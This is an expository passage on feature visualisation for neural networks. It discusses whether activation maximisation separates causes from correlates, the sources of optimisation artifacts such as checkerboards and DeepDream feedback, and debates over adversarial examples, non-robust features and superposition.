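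Tuning does not always produce a clear image. Carloni added penalties designed for chest X-rays, including one for differences between the left and right halves of the image, but still could not make the results interpretable. The clarity of the images in *Feature Visualization* must therefore depend on the network as well as the tuning.

A better reply to Crook is that researchers can test an image's implications on inputs that weren't used to make it, and these predictions can fail however much someone tuned the image. Olah and colleagues ran such a test on the unit that seemed to respond to fur, and found that its dataset examples included a spoon with a texture and colour similar to dog fur.

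But the test supports only the claim about that unit. To learn how many units respond to something people can recognise, researchers would have to fix the settings in advance, choose units at random and count the failures. They would also have to measure both the precision and the recall of each description.

### Learned directions and features

Recent work often applies the algorithm to directions or learned features instead of individual neurons. Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025), in *Probing the Probes*, used it to check directions that were supposed to represent concepts. To find a direction for "car", they trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to separate the activations of a network for photographs with cars from those without. If v is the direction and f(x) is the list of activations for image x, the objective is

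f(x) · v / ‖f(x)‖

The objective is largest when the activations point the same way as the vector v, however strong they are. The optimisation used the 2017 method with random rotation, scaling and cropping.

The image for "car" contained roads and vegetation as well as parts of cars, and so did the photographs that best matched the direction. To test whether the probe relied on these surroundings, the researchers collected photographs without cars that it had wrongly classified as cars, and trained a second probe to detect them. Across 148 concepts, probes trained this way identified the original concept with 74% accuracy on average, compared with 81% for the normal probes and 50% for guessing. When the researchers removed the second probe's direction from the first's, roads and vegetation became far less prominent in the optimised image for "car".

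In this case, the image pointed to a flaw that was not apparent from the probe's accuracy, and two other kinds of evidence supported this finding. For "building", however, many probes relied on the upper corners of the photograph, possibly to detect sky. The researchers noticed this on maps showing which regions influenced the probe, and considered it hard to see with other methods, including optimised images.

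Other researchers maximise features from sparse autoencoders instead of neurons. A sparse autoencoder is a small additional network trained to represent a layer's activations as a combination of features, only a few of which are active for any one input. Researchers hope that these features correspond to a single recognisable thing more often than neurons do. Flovik trained a sparse autoencoder on an image classifier's activations and maximised the feature most closely associated with golf balls. Circular shapes emerged from the noise, then the dimpled texture of a golf ball.

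In *Resolving superposition in AI for interpretability and cross-modal alignment in patient-neuronal images*, Park, Kang and colleagues (2026) did the same for a network that classifies microscope images of nerve cells by whether the cells carry mutations linked to Parkinson's disease. Their autoencoder has gates that switch each feature fully on or off, so the gradient through a gate is zero. For the optimisation, they replaced each gate with a smooth curve that rises from off to on. They ran 2,048 steps with Adam at a starting learning rate of 40. This is 800 times the 2017 value, but the two are hard to compare because the programs scale their images differently.

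Park and colleagues also varied the settings, combining four levels of fine-detail suppression, four sizes of random shift and three random starts to produce 48 images for each feature. They report that the images consistently matched recognisable structures, such as clusters of mitochondria and lysosomes around the nucleus. Researchers can use a grid like this to see which content persists when the settings change, provided they look at all the images and don't just pick the clearest.

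Language models need a different search procedure because text consists of separate words or word pieces, which a program cannot adjust gradually. The goal can still be the same, and *ADAPT* (2026) searches for prompts that maximise the activation of a sparse-autoencoder feature.

For images, Zhou and colleagues propose replacing the search for a single peak with sampling. If p(x) is the probability of image x among natural images and s(x) is the activation of a feature, they draw images with a probability proportional to

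p(x) × exp(β s(x))

The number β sets how strongly the activation counts. The most probable image under this formula is the one that maximises s(x) + (1/β) log p(x), which is the usual objective with −log p(x) as the penalty and 1/β as its weight. Gradient ascent searches for that one image, while sampling produces many images that are fairly natural and activate the neuron fairly strongly. The samples show more of the variety in what activates a feature, but they depend on a generative model to estimate which images are natural.

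## Does optimisation separate causes from what merely co-occurs?

The main argument for optimisation in *Feature Visualization* is that the optimised image contains what makes a unit fire and leaves out what only appears alongside it in photographs. Olah and colleagues' examples include three units of InceptionV1. The photographs that activate the first most strongly show baseballs, and its optimised image shows stripes. For the second, the photographs show animal faces and the optimised image shows snouts. For the third, the photographs show clouds and the optimised image shows a fluffy texture.

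Each optimised image implies testable predictions. For example, the snout unit should keep firing when something covers the rest of the face, and the fluffiness unit should fire for a sheep but not for a flat grey sky. The article shows the two kinds of picture side by side but reports no such tests for these units, so the pairs illustrate the claim without establishing it.

### The premises of the argument

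The argument needs four premises, most of which the article leaves implicit:

1. In photographs, the cause of a unit's activation appears together with other things, so the strongest photographs cannot show which of them matters.
2. Gradient ascent adds to an image only what raises the unit's activation.
3. Whatever raises the activation in a constructed image also raises it in photographs.
4. A person who looks at the constructed image can tell what the relevant content is.

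Testing whether people read the images correctly requires experiments on people. *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues, 2021) reports one such experiment, in which the images gave little advantage over photographs. The other premises concern the network and the optimisation.

Few people dispute that photographs can show both what causes a neuron to fire and things that merely appear alongside it. In Carloni's example, the images that activate a unit most strongly all contain both a cat and a basketball.

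Chalupka, Perona and Eberhardt (2014), in *Visual Causal Feature Learning*, distinguish causes from correlates by what happens when someone edits the image. In their example, one hidden factor produces a vertical bar in an image and separately makes some behaviour more likely. Another hidden factor produces a horizontal bar, which itself makes the behaviour more likely. Both bars predict the behaviour in a collection of images, but only painting in a horizontal bar changes the probability of the behaviour. They therefore call the horizontal bar the visual cause and the vertical bar a spurious correlate.

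A unit's activation depends only on the image, so no hidden factor can affect it by another route. The same pixels produce the same activation whether they came from a camera or an optimisation program. The only difficulty in identifying what causes a unit to fire is that some properties of photographs, such as stitches and roundness, nearly always vary together.

### Observing an input and setting it

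The standard notation for this difference is Judea Pearl's do-operator. The expression E[Y | X = x] is the average of Y among the cases where X happens to equal x. E[Y | do(X = x)] is the average of Y when someone sets X to x and lets the other inputs vary as usual.

An input can predict a function's output perfectly without affecting it. *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) shows this with a function of two inputs, f(x₁, x₂) = x₁. In the data, each input is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the two are always equal. Whenever x₂ is 1, the output is 1, so x₂ predicts the output perfectly. But setting x₂ to 1 leaves the average output at 1/2, because the function ignores x₂. No amount of such data could reveal that the function ignores x₂, since the two inputs never differ.

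Hesse and colleagues describe feature visualisation as a search for the image x̃ that gives a chosen neuron its highest activation under the intervention do(x := x̃). They treat everything between the image x and the neuron as a single causal step. Because the program sets every pixel, photographers' habits don't directly influence the result, though they can still influence it through what the network learned in training.

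An intervention is stronger evidence than an observation, but it supports only certain conclusions. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller et al., 2026) applies Pearl's three levels of causal claims to research on language models. Associational claims are about what occurs together, interventional claims about what a change does, and counterfactual claims about what would have happened in a particular case with a different input. Evidence for a claim at one level does not by itself support a claim at the next. By this scheme, the photographs that activate a unit most are associational evidence, and an optimised image is interventional evidence. "This photograph activated the unit because of the stitches" is a counterfactual claim, which neither method tests.

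Optimisation also changes all the pixels, so the result shows only that the image as a whole is enough to produce the activation. It does not show that every part of the image is needed, or that any one part would be enough. *Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations* (2020) distinguishes these properties. Part of an input is necessary if changing it alone would have changed the output, and sufficient if it produces the output whatever the rest of the input contains. By this definition, a complete image is trivially sufficient, because nothing else is left to vary. The claim that stripes are sufficient is much stronger, since it has to hold for stripes on any background.

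Testing whether a pattern is necessary by erasing it can also mislead. An image optimised for a channel usually repeats a pattern many times. If a researcher measures the channel by its highest activation at any position, erasing one copy may change nothing, even though the channel responds only to that pattern.

### An example with two inputs

A unit with only two inputs shows why gradient ascent can leave out a correlate. Let s be the amount of stripes in an image and b the degree to which it looks like a ball. Both have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 across a collection of photographs, and the correlation between them is 0.9. The unit computes

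a = 2s + 0b

so its weights are w = (2, 0), and the ball has no effect on it.

The gradient of the activation is w for every input. Starting from s = 0 and b = 0, gradient ascent increases s and leaves b unchanged. When the activation reaches 6, s = 3 and b = 0, so the input contains stripes but no ball.

In the photographs, the result depends on the covariance matrix Σ, which lists how much each input varies and how much the two vary together:

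Σ = [1, 0.9; 0.9, 1]

Averaging the photographs, with each one weighted by the activation it produces, gives

Σw = (1 × 2 + 0.9 × 0, 0.9 × 2 + 1 × 0) = (2, 1.8)

If s and b follow a normal distribution, the photographs with an activation of 6 have an average s of 3 and an average b of 2.7, so their average contains almost as much ball as stripes. A researcher who looks at them sees striped balls and may well conclude that the unit detects balls.

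This problem also arises in animal experiments, where neuroscientists often estimate what a sensory neuron responds to by averaging the stimuli, weighting each by the neuron's response. *Estimating Receptive Fields from Responses to Natural Stimuli with Asymmetric Intensity Distributions* (Lesica, Ishii and colleagues, 2008) simulated a neuron with the weights 0.3 and −0.15. The weighted average recovered these weights when the stimuli were uncorrelated noise. When the stimuli were correlated, the average shifted towards the direction in which they varied most.

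A standard correction is to multiply the average by the inverse of Σ. In the example with stripes and balls, this turns (2, 1.8) back into (2, 0). Photographs can therefore separate a cause from its correlates, provided that the two sometimes occur apart and someone has measured both in every photograph. But the correction becomes unreliable when correlations are strong, as they are in natural images. Lesica and colleagues point out that the rarest kinds of variation then have the greatest influence on the estimate, and measurement noise can overwhelm it. The correction as described here also applies to a nearly linear response, whereas a deep unit's response is far from linear. Optimisation needs no list of candidate properties, which may be its main practical advantage.

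Adding a regulariser to the objective can remove this separation. Suppose the program maximises the activation minus a penalty for improbable inputs. For normally distributed data, minus the log probability of an input x is ½ xᵀΣ⁻¹x plus a constant. With this penalty the best input is Σw, or (2, 1.8), which includes the ball in exactly the proportion found in the photographs. A penalty of ½(s² + b²), which only limits the size of the values, gives (2, 0), which leaves the ball out. The causal argument therefore applies to gradient ascent that uses no information about which things occur together in photographs, and each piece of such information weakens the argument.

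### Weights that only cancel noise

In the example, the gradient points towards what the unit detects, but it doesn't always. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) gives a case with two inputs, x₁ = s + d and x₂ = d, where s is a signal and d is a disturbance. A unit with weights (1, −1) computes x₁ − x₂ = s and recovers the signal exactly.

For instance, x₁ could be the brightness of a spot on a wall, which depends on the paint and the lighting, and x₂ the brightness of the bare wall around it, which depends only on the lighting. The unit measures how pale the paint is, regardless of the lighting. Gradient ascent brightens the spot and darkens the wall by the same amount, even though the wall's brightness alone contains no information about the paint. Statisticians call d a suppressor variable.

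If s and d are independent and each has variance 1, then Σw = (1, 0). The photographs that activate the unit most strongly show, on average, a bright spot on a wall of ordinary brightness. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) analyses a similar case and finds that Σw gives the suppressor no importance, while the weights give it some.

Darkening the wall raises the activation, so the wall is a cause in the sense used here and belongs in the optimised image. But a person who takes the image as a picture of what the unit detects would wrongly include dark walls. The gradient shows what would change the activation, while the average photograph shows what a high activation usually indicates. The gradient is the better guide to what the unit detects in the baseball example, and the average photograph is the better guide in the wall example.

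### Correlates that the network has learned

The zero weight on the ball was an assumption. Training could also have produced a unit that computes a = 2s + 0.5b, because balls help to predict whatever the unit is useful for. Its gradient is (2, 0.5), so the optimised input contains some ball, in proportion to the ball's effect. In the photographs, Σw = (2.45, 2.3), which makes the ball look nearly as important as the stripes.

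Optimisation therefore drops correlates that the network ignores and shows those that it learned to use, which are real causes of activation. The arms attached to the dumbbells in the *Inceptionism* post are probably a correlate that the network learned to use. Mordvintsev and colleagues regarded them as a fault in training that visualisation could help to correct.

Carloni found many more cases in a later version of Inception. His optimised images for "llama" and "zebra" contained diamond-shaped wire fences and wooden slats, like those in zoo photographs. The images for "hammer", "screw", "burrito" and "rifle" included fingers, hands or arms, and those for "plate" included forks, knives and glasses.

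He takes this as evidence that optimised images cannot separate the features that determine a label from those that merely accompany it. This is correct, but it concerns causal relations in the world outside the computer, which Janzing and colleagues insist on distinguishing from the causes of an algorithm's output. A fence may raise a network's score for "llama" even though it does not make an animal a llama. A researcher needs to know about llamas to recognise that the network should not have learned this. Carloni notes that such common sense helps much less with specialised images such as X-rays.

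His images alone do not prove that fences raise the score, since he did not test the network on photographs of empty enclosures. Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022), in *Spurious Features Everywhere*, ran tests of this kind for other categories. They used a classifier trained to resist small, deliberate alterations of its input, because their method would have produced only meaningless noise with an ordinary one. They split the score for each ImageNet category into components that capture different groups of training photographs. For each component, they started from a plain grey image and optimised it for 200 steps to increase the component's contribution to the score.

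One component for "hummingbird" was most active for training photographs of hummingbirds at a bird feeder. Its optimised image showed the feeder and no bird. The researchers then searched for real photographs of feeders without hummingbirds and found some that four different classifiers all labelled "hummingbird". The classifiers gave this label even to photographs of bees on a feeder, although "bee" is a separate category. The same happened with graffiti and "freight car", and with eucalyptus leaves and "koala".

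This is better evidence for the 2017 argument than the original pairs of pictures. The training photographs mixed the bird with the feeder, the optimised image contained only the feeder, and real photographs then confirmed that a feeder alone could be enough. Two people agreed on 322 such features in 233 of the 1,000 categories. A feature counted if its optimised image mainly showed an object that did not belong to the category, and if that object appeared consistently in the training photographs.

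The photographs do not show how often a feeder alone is enough to mislead a classifier, because the researchers kept only those that the classifiers had mislabelled. Classifiers that played no part in the selection give a better indication. Neuhaus and colleagues collected 75 photographs for each of 100 features and measured how reliably a classifier gave genuine members of a category a higher probability than photographs with only the feature. A classifier that ignored the feature should score 1, and guessing gives 0.5. A vision transformer trained only on the standard ImageNet categories scored 0.85, which suggests that different networks learn many of the same correlates from the same training photographs. The network that had produced the optimised images scored 0.63, but this is partly a result of the selection.

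*Salient ImageNet* (2021) tests the reverse, whether a classifier does worse without the correlate. The researchers marked regions of training photographs that contained a suspected correlate and covered them with random noise. Accuracy fell by 46 percentage points for "wok", 32 for "plate" and 8 for "desk". But Neuhaus and colleagues report that covering the objects themselves with noise had a similar effect overall, so the drops may partly reflect damage to the image. Hesse and colleagues describe a more general problem: removing an object from a photograph always means putting something else in its place, and the replacement may also affect the unit.

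### Content that has no effect

Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025) argue in *VITAL* that an optimised image may contain irrelevant content, because maximising a neuron's activation does not penalise such content. Their example is a neuron that detects part of an animal's face. Many training photographs show animals outdoors, so the neuron is often active at the same time as neurons that detect grass. Grass could then appear in the optimised image.

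But the objective doesn't reward adding grass either. In the example with two inputs, the gradient for b is zero, so if the starting noise has b = 0.3, gradient ascent leaves it at 0.3 while s keeps growing. Görgün and colleagues observe that irrelevant areas of their images stay mostly unchanged during optimisation and are essentially noise.

Irrelevant content can still enter the image in several ways. A program that stores the image as waves changes the whole image whenever it adjusts one wave, so improving a snout in one place can leave faint patterns elsewhere. Content that raised the activation early on may stop mattering later but remain because nothing erases it. Terms added to the objective for other purposes can also introduce content, such as the stray eyes produced by the diversity term in *Feature Visualization*. If grass itself raises the activation, however, the network has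 learned it as a correlate, and the image correctly includes it.

*VITAL* uses a photograph to show that relevant and irrelevant channels can be active together in real images. For a neuron that detects ears, it compares two channels in an earlier part of the network. One is active at the ears and the other in the background, but only the first contributes to the ear neuron's activation. This does not show that gradient ascent reproduces the irrelevant activity. Irrelevant activity is a greater problem for methods that make an optimised image match the activity recorded from photographs. *VITAL* uses such a method, and weights each channel by its relevance partly for this reason.

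A researcher cannot assume that everything visible in an optimised image affects the unit. Even so, optimised images are less prone than dataset examples to include things that merely co-occur with the cause. For a stitch detector, nearly all the photographs will contain a ball, whereas plain gradient ascent has no systematic tendency to draw one.

### From constructed images to photographs

The premise that constructed images and photographs activate a unit in the same way is much harder to defend. It holds in the two-input example because the unit is linear, so stripes have the same effect on it in every context. The premise matters because the optimised input is very unlike the data. Among photographs with s = 3, the ball value b has a mean of 2.7 and a standard deviation of only 0.44, so fewer than one in a billion would have b = 0, as the optimised input does. A real unit's gradient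 changes from image to image, so a pattern that raises its activation in an image so unlike any photograph may do nothing in ordinary images.

Some evidence suggests that an image patch's effect on a channel carries over from one photograph to another. Hesse and colleagues took the 100 photographs that most activated each channel in the last convolutional layer of VGG19, an image classifier, and pasted small patches from other photographs into a corner of each. The average activation was 2.98 before pasting. It rose to 3.88 with patches that strongly activated the channel elsewhere, and fell to 2.68 with random patches and to 0.94 with patches that the channel responded to least. All these patches came from photographs, so the experiment doesn't show whether content invented by an optimiser has the same effect.

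Even a linear unit can break the link between constructed images and ordinary behaviour. Suppose the unit has a third input h, some fine pattern that is almost absent from photographs. It varies independently of stripes and balls, with a standard deviation of 0.01, and the unit gives it a large weight:

a = 2s + 0b + 5h

In photographs, the fine pattern (h) accounts for less than 0.1% of the variation in the activation, and stripes (s) account for nearly all the rest. But the gradient is (2, 0, 5), so gradient ascent increases h faster than s. When the activation reaches 6, s is about 0.41 and h is about 1.03, more than 100 standard deviations above its mean. The ball is still missing, as the 2017 argument predicts, but the fine pattern now provides 86% of the activation. Removing it would make the activation collapse, so it counts as a cause by that test, although it has almost nothing to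 do with why the unit fires for photographs. The high-frequency patterns that fill unconstrained optimised images seem to work in much the same way.

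## Where do the artifacts come from?

The noise that fills unconstrained optimised images is mostly high-frequency, meaning it changes sharply from one pixel to the next. Nguyen and colleagues show an image produced by gradient ascent from random noise for the "bell pepper" unit of an ImageNet classifier. The network classifies it as a bell pepper, but a person sees only coloured static. Olah and colleagues found that carefully tuning the step size does not prevent this noise, and that a long enough run tends to show some of what the unit detects as well, but the noise still dominates the image.

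*Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025) still lists high-frequency noise among the method's central challenges. In *Deep Dreams Are Made of This*, Szokalski and Modrzejewski (2026) studied Stable Diffusion 1.5, a network that generates pictures by removing noise step by step. They normally started the optimisation from a picture that the network had generated while they artificially strengthened the unit. Without this starting picture, the result was high-frequency noise for every unit they tried.

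### Many small effects

Part of the explanation is that an image has a very large number of inputs. In the earlier example of a linear unit, a single fine pattern had a large weight of 5. The same thing happens if that pattern is replaced by 10,000 separate ones, each with a weight of only 0.05:

a = 2s + 0b + 0.05(h₁ + h₂ + … + h₁₀₀₀₀)

As before, s is the amount of stripes and b is the resemblance to a ball. Each fine pattern is almost absent from photographs, where its amount has a standard deviation of 0.01, compared with 1 for the stripes. If the fine patterns vary independently, all 10,000 together account for less than 0.1% of the variation in the activation.

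To compare images of equal strength, suppose that every image has a norm of 1, where the norm is the square root of the sum of the squared inputs. The image with the highest activation is then proportional to the weights, and its activation is

√(2² + 10,000 × 0.05²) = √29 ≈ 5.4

An image of pure stripes reaches only 2. In the best image, the fine patterns make up 25/29 of the sum of squares, or about 86% of the image's energy, and the stripes make up the rest. With 40,000 fine patterns, their share would be 96%.

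None of these patterns needs to be strong. When the activation reaches 6, each has a value of about 0.01, which is normal for a photograph. But in photographs the values are positive about as often as negative, so their effects nearly cancel. In the optimised image all 10,000 are positive, and their effects add up.

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) uses the same reasoning to explain why tiny changes to an image can alter a classifier's answer. Even if each input can change by only a small fixed amount, the total effect on a linear unit can grow in proportion to the number of inputs. In the example, raising every fine pattern by 0.01 adds 5 to the activation, compared with 0.02 for raising the stripes by the same amount.

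Deep networks are not linear, however, so the example does not fully describe them. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested whether a network behaves like a single linear function between an image and its altered version. The path between the two crossed many regions with different linear functions, more than a path in a random direction did. Noise can arise without nonlinearity, as the example shows, but in deep networks it probably has additional causes.

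### Checkerboards in the gradient

One such cause is the way convolutional networks shrink an image as it passes through the layers. A strided convolution moves its window of weights by two or more positions at a time instead of one. Pooling divides the image into small windows and keeps one number for each, either the maximum or the average. Both operations can leave a regular pattern in the gradient. For a strided convolution, it arises as follows:

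1. In the forward pass, the window covers some pixels more often than others, or always multiplies certain pixels by the same weight.
2. In the backward pass, each window sends its gradient back to the pixels it covered, multiplied by the same weights.
3. The program adds up what each pixel receives. Neighbouring pixels get different totals, in a pattern that repeats across the image.
4. Gradient ascent adds a small multiple of this pattern to the image at every step.

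For example, a window that is three pixels wide and moves along a row two pixels at a time covers pixels 1 to 3, then 3 to 5, then 5 to 7. Pixels 3 and 5 fall in two windows, and pixels 4 and 6 in only one. If the window's weights are all 1, the gradient therefore alternates between 2 and 1 whatever the image shows. In two dimensions the patterns for rows and columns multiply, so some pixels receive four times as much gradient as others. *Deconvolution and Checkerboard Artifacts* (Odena, Dumoulin and Olah, 2016) describes this uneven overlap and traces similar patterns in the output of image generators to it.

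Artifacts can appear even when the window covers every pixel equally often. *Smooth Deep Saliency* (Herdt, Schmidt and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with a uniform image of 16 by 16 pixels. A 2 by 2 window moves two pixels at a time, so it covers every pixel exactly once. Its lower-right weight is −1 and the other three are 1. If the objective is the sum of all the outputs, the gradient is −1 for every second pixel in every second row and 1 for the rest. Gradient ascent therefore darkens those pixels and brightens the others, which turns the uniform image into a grid.

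Max-pooling adds a less regular kind of noise. Only the largest value in a window affects the output, so that value receives the whole gradient and its neighbours receive none. Average-pooling divides the gradient equally. *Saliency Strikes Back* (Muzellec, Fel and colleagues, 2023) measured the high frequencies in the gradients of ResNet50, an image classifier, and found a jump at each max-pooling step. Replacing max-pooling with average-pooling clearly reduced the high frequencies. An untrained ResNet50 showed a similar trend, so at least this part of the noise comes from the network's design and not from anything a unit has learned.

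Classifiers can also be almost as accurate without much of the checkerboard pattern. Herdt and colleagues replaced all but the first strided convolution in several classifiers with a smoother way of shrinking the image, and trained the replacements to reproduce the original outputs. The gradients in the hidden layers became less noisy. Accuracy on ImageNet fell by at most 0.17 percentage points, though individual predictions changed somewhat.

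Muzellec and colleagues found that after they removed the high frequencies from the gradient, it predicted how a classifier's output would respond to small changes in an image almost as well as before. But this noise can still harm feature visualisation, because gradient ascent moves the image in the direction of the gradient, so any high frequencies in the gradient enter the image at every step.

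### DeepDream

DeepDream, the technique from the *Inceptionism* post, usually starts from a photograph and amplifies whatever a chosen layer already responds to in it. Mordvintsev and colleagues describe the instruction to the network as "Whatever you see there, I want more of it!" The objective adds up squared activations, and the gradient of a² is 2a times the gradient of a, so the units with the highest activations have the most influence on the next change to the image.

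Suppose two units respond to unrelated patterns and have activations of 3 and 1. If each step raises both activations by 20%, after ten steps they are about 18.6 and 6.2. The gap has grown from 2 to 12.4, and the pattern that was slightly more noticeable at the start now dominates. A unit with zero activation has no influence.

This feedback explains the animals that appear in clouds. A cloud shaped vaguely like a bird weakly activates units that detect parts of birds. The program changes the cloud to raise these activations, which makes it more like a bird, and the units respond more strongly on the next pass. After many passes, a detailed bird appears. Mordvintsev and colleagues attribute the animals to the training data, which was mostly pictures of animals.

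The first DeepDream image, from May 2015, shows the same influence. Miller recounts in *DeepDream* that Mordvintsev took a photograph of a cat and a beagle and gave the network only the part with the cat. The result was a creature with two sets of eyes on its head, another on its haunches, and dog-like features all over its body. The network had learned from pictures of 118 breeds of dog but only a few kinds of cat.

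A DeepDream picture gives information about a whole layer. Early layers add only strokes and simple ornaments. Animals in the picture show that the layer contains many units for animal parts, and suggest what the training data contained.

A DeepDream image is poor evidence about any one unit. The objective combines all the units in the layer, so the image doesn't show which of them produced, say, an eye. The starting photograph also determines which units contribute. Mordvintsev and colleagues found that horizons tended to fill with towers and pagodas, while birds and insects appeared among leaves. Because the feedback exaggerates weak responses, a clear bird may come from units that barely responded to a cloud in the original photograph.

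### Other kinds of artifact

Artifacts also come from the objective and from the constraints researchers add to make images clearer. Changing the suspected source and rerunning the optimisation is often the simplest way to identify these artifacts.

| Artifact | Source | What to change |
|---|---|---|
| Fine noise and checkerboards | Many small weights; strided convolutions and pooling | The position of the image at each step |
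| Repeated motifs | An objective that rewards every copy; pixel-by-pixel changes | The objective, for example from a channel to a single neuron |
| Remnants or exaggerations of the starting image | Feedback, or a search that stays close to its start | The starting image |
| Stray objects, such as eyes | A diversity term | The weight of the term |
| Realistic details of unclear origin | A learned prior | The prior |

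The first of these checks works for DeepDream. Odena and colleagues got severe artifacts when they kept the image in a fixed position. Moving it at each step reduced them, because the grid pattern then fell on different pixels each time and partly cancelled out.

Repeated motifs are harder to interpret. Even after researchers suppress the noise, an image for "bell pepper" may contain scattered pieces of several peppers instead of one whole pepper. Nguyen and colleagues consider two explanations. The network may have learned only local properties, such as shiny green skin, in which case the image is accurate. Or the optimisation may cause the repetition, because adding another patch of skin is easier than coordinating thousands of pixels to form a single pepper.

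Görgün and colleagues found highly repetitive patterns in newer networks too, including vision transformers, which process an image as a set of patches. They point out that such repetition shows up as an unusually large number of high activations within one channel. Comparing this number with the number in photographs is more objective than judging the image by eye.

Szokalski and Modrzejewski give an example of a starting image that persisted. They optimised one feature separately for three stages of the image-generating process. Two stages gave clear human figures, with activations of 6.7 and 3.4. The third reached only 1.8 and gave a plain image that resembled the starting picture. Someone who didn't compare it with that picture might have concluded that the feature detects plain surfaces at this stage.

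One image is not enough to identify an artifact. Stray eyes, for example, can come from the diversity term, but the eyes in the fur detector's image appeared without it. With a learned prior, any part of the image may be an artifact, because the generative model can add convincing details that the unit does not respond to.

### Are the noise patterns features?

The noise in unconstrained images is closely related to adversarial examples, which are inputs altered, often imperceptibly, so that a network responds in a way people would not expect. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (Buckner, 2020) describes a well-known case in which a faint pattern added to a photograph of a panda made a network classify it as a gibbon with 99.3% confidence. Gradient ascent can produce both kinds of image. Nguyen and colleagues explain that starting from random noise tends to give an unrecognisable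 image, while starting from a photograph of a school bus can give a nearly identical photograph that the network labels "ostrich".

Olah and colleagues describe the noise as a way of activating neurons that does not occur in real life. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) challenge this view in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. They argue that photographs contain faint patterns that people cannot recognise but that help predict the category, and that networks learn to use these patterns.

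For a task with two categories, labelled y = 1 and y = −1, they call a feature f useful if it correlates with the label:

E[y f(x)] ≥ ρ, for some ρ > 0

Here E is the average over the data. A useful feature is robust if the correlation remains positive even when an adversary makes the worst possible small change δ to each image:

E[min_δ y f(x + δ)] ≥ γ, for some γ > 0

A useful feature that fails this second test is non-robust. It predicts the category in ordinary photographs, but a small alteration can reverse it.

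To test whether such features exist, the researchers took the training photographs in CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten categories. They altered each one slightly so that a standard classifier assigned it to a randomly chosen category, and then relabelled it with that category. To a person, the new collection looked like ordinary photographs with wrong labels. The researchers trained a new classifier on these photographs and tested it on unaltered ones with correct labels.

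| Training data | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original photographs and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered photographs, random new labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered photographs, one fixed new label per category | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would give 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10. The last row is the strictest test, because if every cat in the training data is labelled "dog", a classifier that relies on what people can see will call real cats dogs. The new classifiers still did far better than guessing, so the faint changes must have contained information that also helps to classify ordinary photographs.

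Ilyas and colleagues argue that constraints that make feature visualisations easier for people to understand also hide predictive features that the network uses, and they cite the 2017 article among their examples. On this view, an image without noise can be a less faithful picture of what activates a unit.

But the experiment does not show that all noise in optimised images is of this kind. It used photographs with small changes meant to alter a classifier's final answer, whereas feature visualisation builds images from scratch to activate a hidden unit. Ilyas and colleagues also acknowledge that adversarial examples can have other origins, and cite an experiment in which Preetum Nakkiran constructed some that taught a new classifier nothing useful. The checkerboard patterns that appear in untrained networks can't come from training photographs either.

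In the linear example, the disagreement depends on whether the fine patterns vary together in photographs. So far, the 10,000 patterns varied independently. Suppose instead that each pair has a correlation of 0.1, while each pattern is as faint as before. Their effects no longer cancel, and together they account for about 38% of the variation in the unit's activation. The weights, the gradient and the unconstrained optimised image are the same in both cases, so the image cannot show whether the fine patterns matter in photographs. Finding that out requires measurements on photographs.

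In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023), Li, Wang and colleagues tested whether non-robust features are useful outside ordinary classification. They built training sets that contained mainly robust or mainly non-robust features and trained networks on them by several methods. For each method, they divided the resulting accuracy by the accuracy with unaltered images. On a small version of ImageNet, non-robust features scored 0.65 with ordinary supervised training but only 0.14 with a diffusion model, which learns to restore noisy images. Robust features scored 0.88 and 0.86. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts that work for one kind of training.

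This matters for whether the patterns really belong to a category, but much less for what activates a unit, because a classifier can depend on a shortcut, such as the arm in photographs of dumbbells. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) also questions how sharply the patterns differ from recognisable features. It argues that some patterns that look meaningless by themselves are entangled with patterns people can recognise, while others are quirks of the dataset.

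Part of the disagreement is about the word "artifact". Buckner contrasts artifacts with random noise and with genuine properties of the thing being studied. A lens flare in a photograph, for example, helps locate a light source, but its shape and colour depend partly on the lens. Whether a flare counts as an artifact also depends on the purpose, since a film director may add flares deliberately. Similarly, noise that activates a unit is a genuine finding for someone studying how to deceive a network, but it may mislead someone who wants to know why the unit fires for photographs.

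### Overlapping features

A more recent explanation is superposition. A network may represent more features than it has neurons by assigning them overlapping directions in activation space, so activating one feature slightly activates others. This interference is usually small in natural inputs because only a few features are active at once, but an optimiser can activate many overlapping features together.

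Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, argue that this is why adversarial alterations look like noise. They consist of faint traces of many features that share only their overlap with the target. If the target overlaps with feature i by ε_i, and the alteration activates that feature by δ_i, the target's activation rises by Σ δ_i ε_i. As with the 10,000 fine patterns, each term can be negligible while the sum is large. Gorton and Lewis also use this to explain why Ilyas and colleagues found that a new classifier can learn from the alterations, which contain traces of features that are useful in photographs.

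Experiments tested the theory in small artificial networks that compressed 100 features into 20 hidden units. Networks with more superposition were generally more vulnerable to adversarial examples, and training them to resist such examples reduced the superposition. In ResNet18, a real image classifier, superposition could be measured only indirectly, by how accurately a sparse autoencoder reproduced the activations. The autoencoder was more accurate for versions of the network that resisted adversarial examples, as the theory predicts.

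In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) calculated the most effective alteration for artificial networks whose feature overlaps they knew. A gradient method found very similar alterations, with cosine similarities to the calculated ones between 0.92 and 0.97, where 1 means the same direction and random alterations score about 0. They conclude that superposition is enough to make a network vulnerable but is not the only possible cause.

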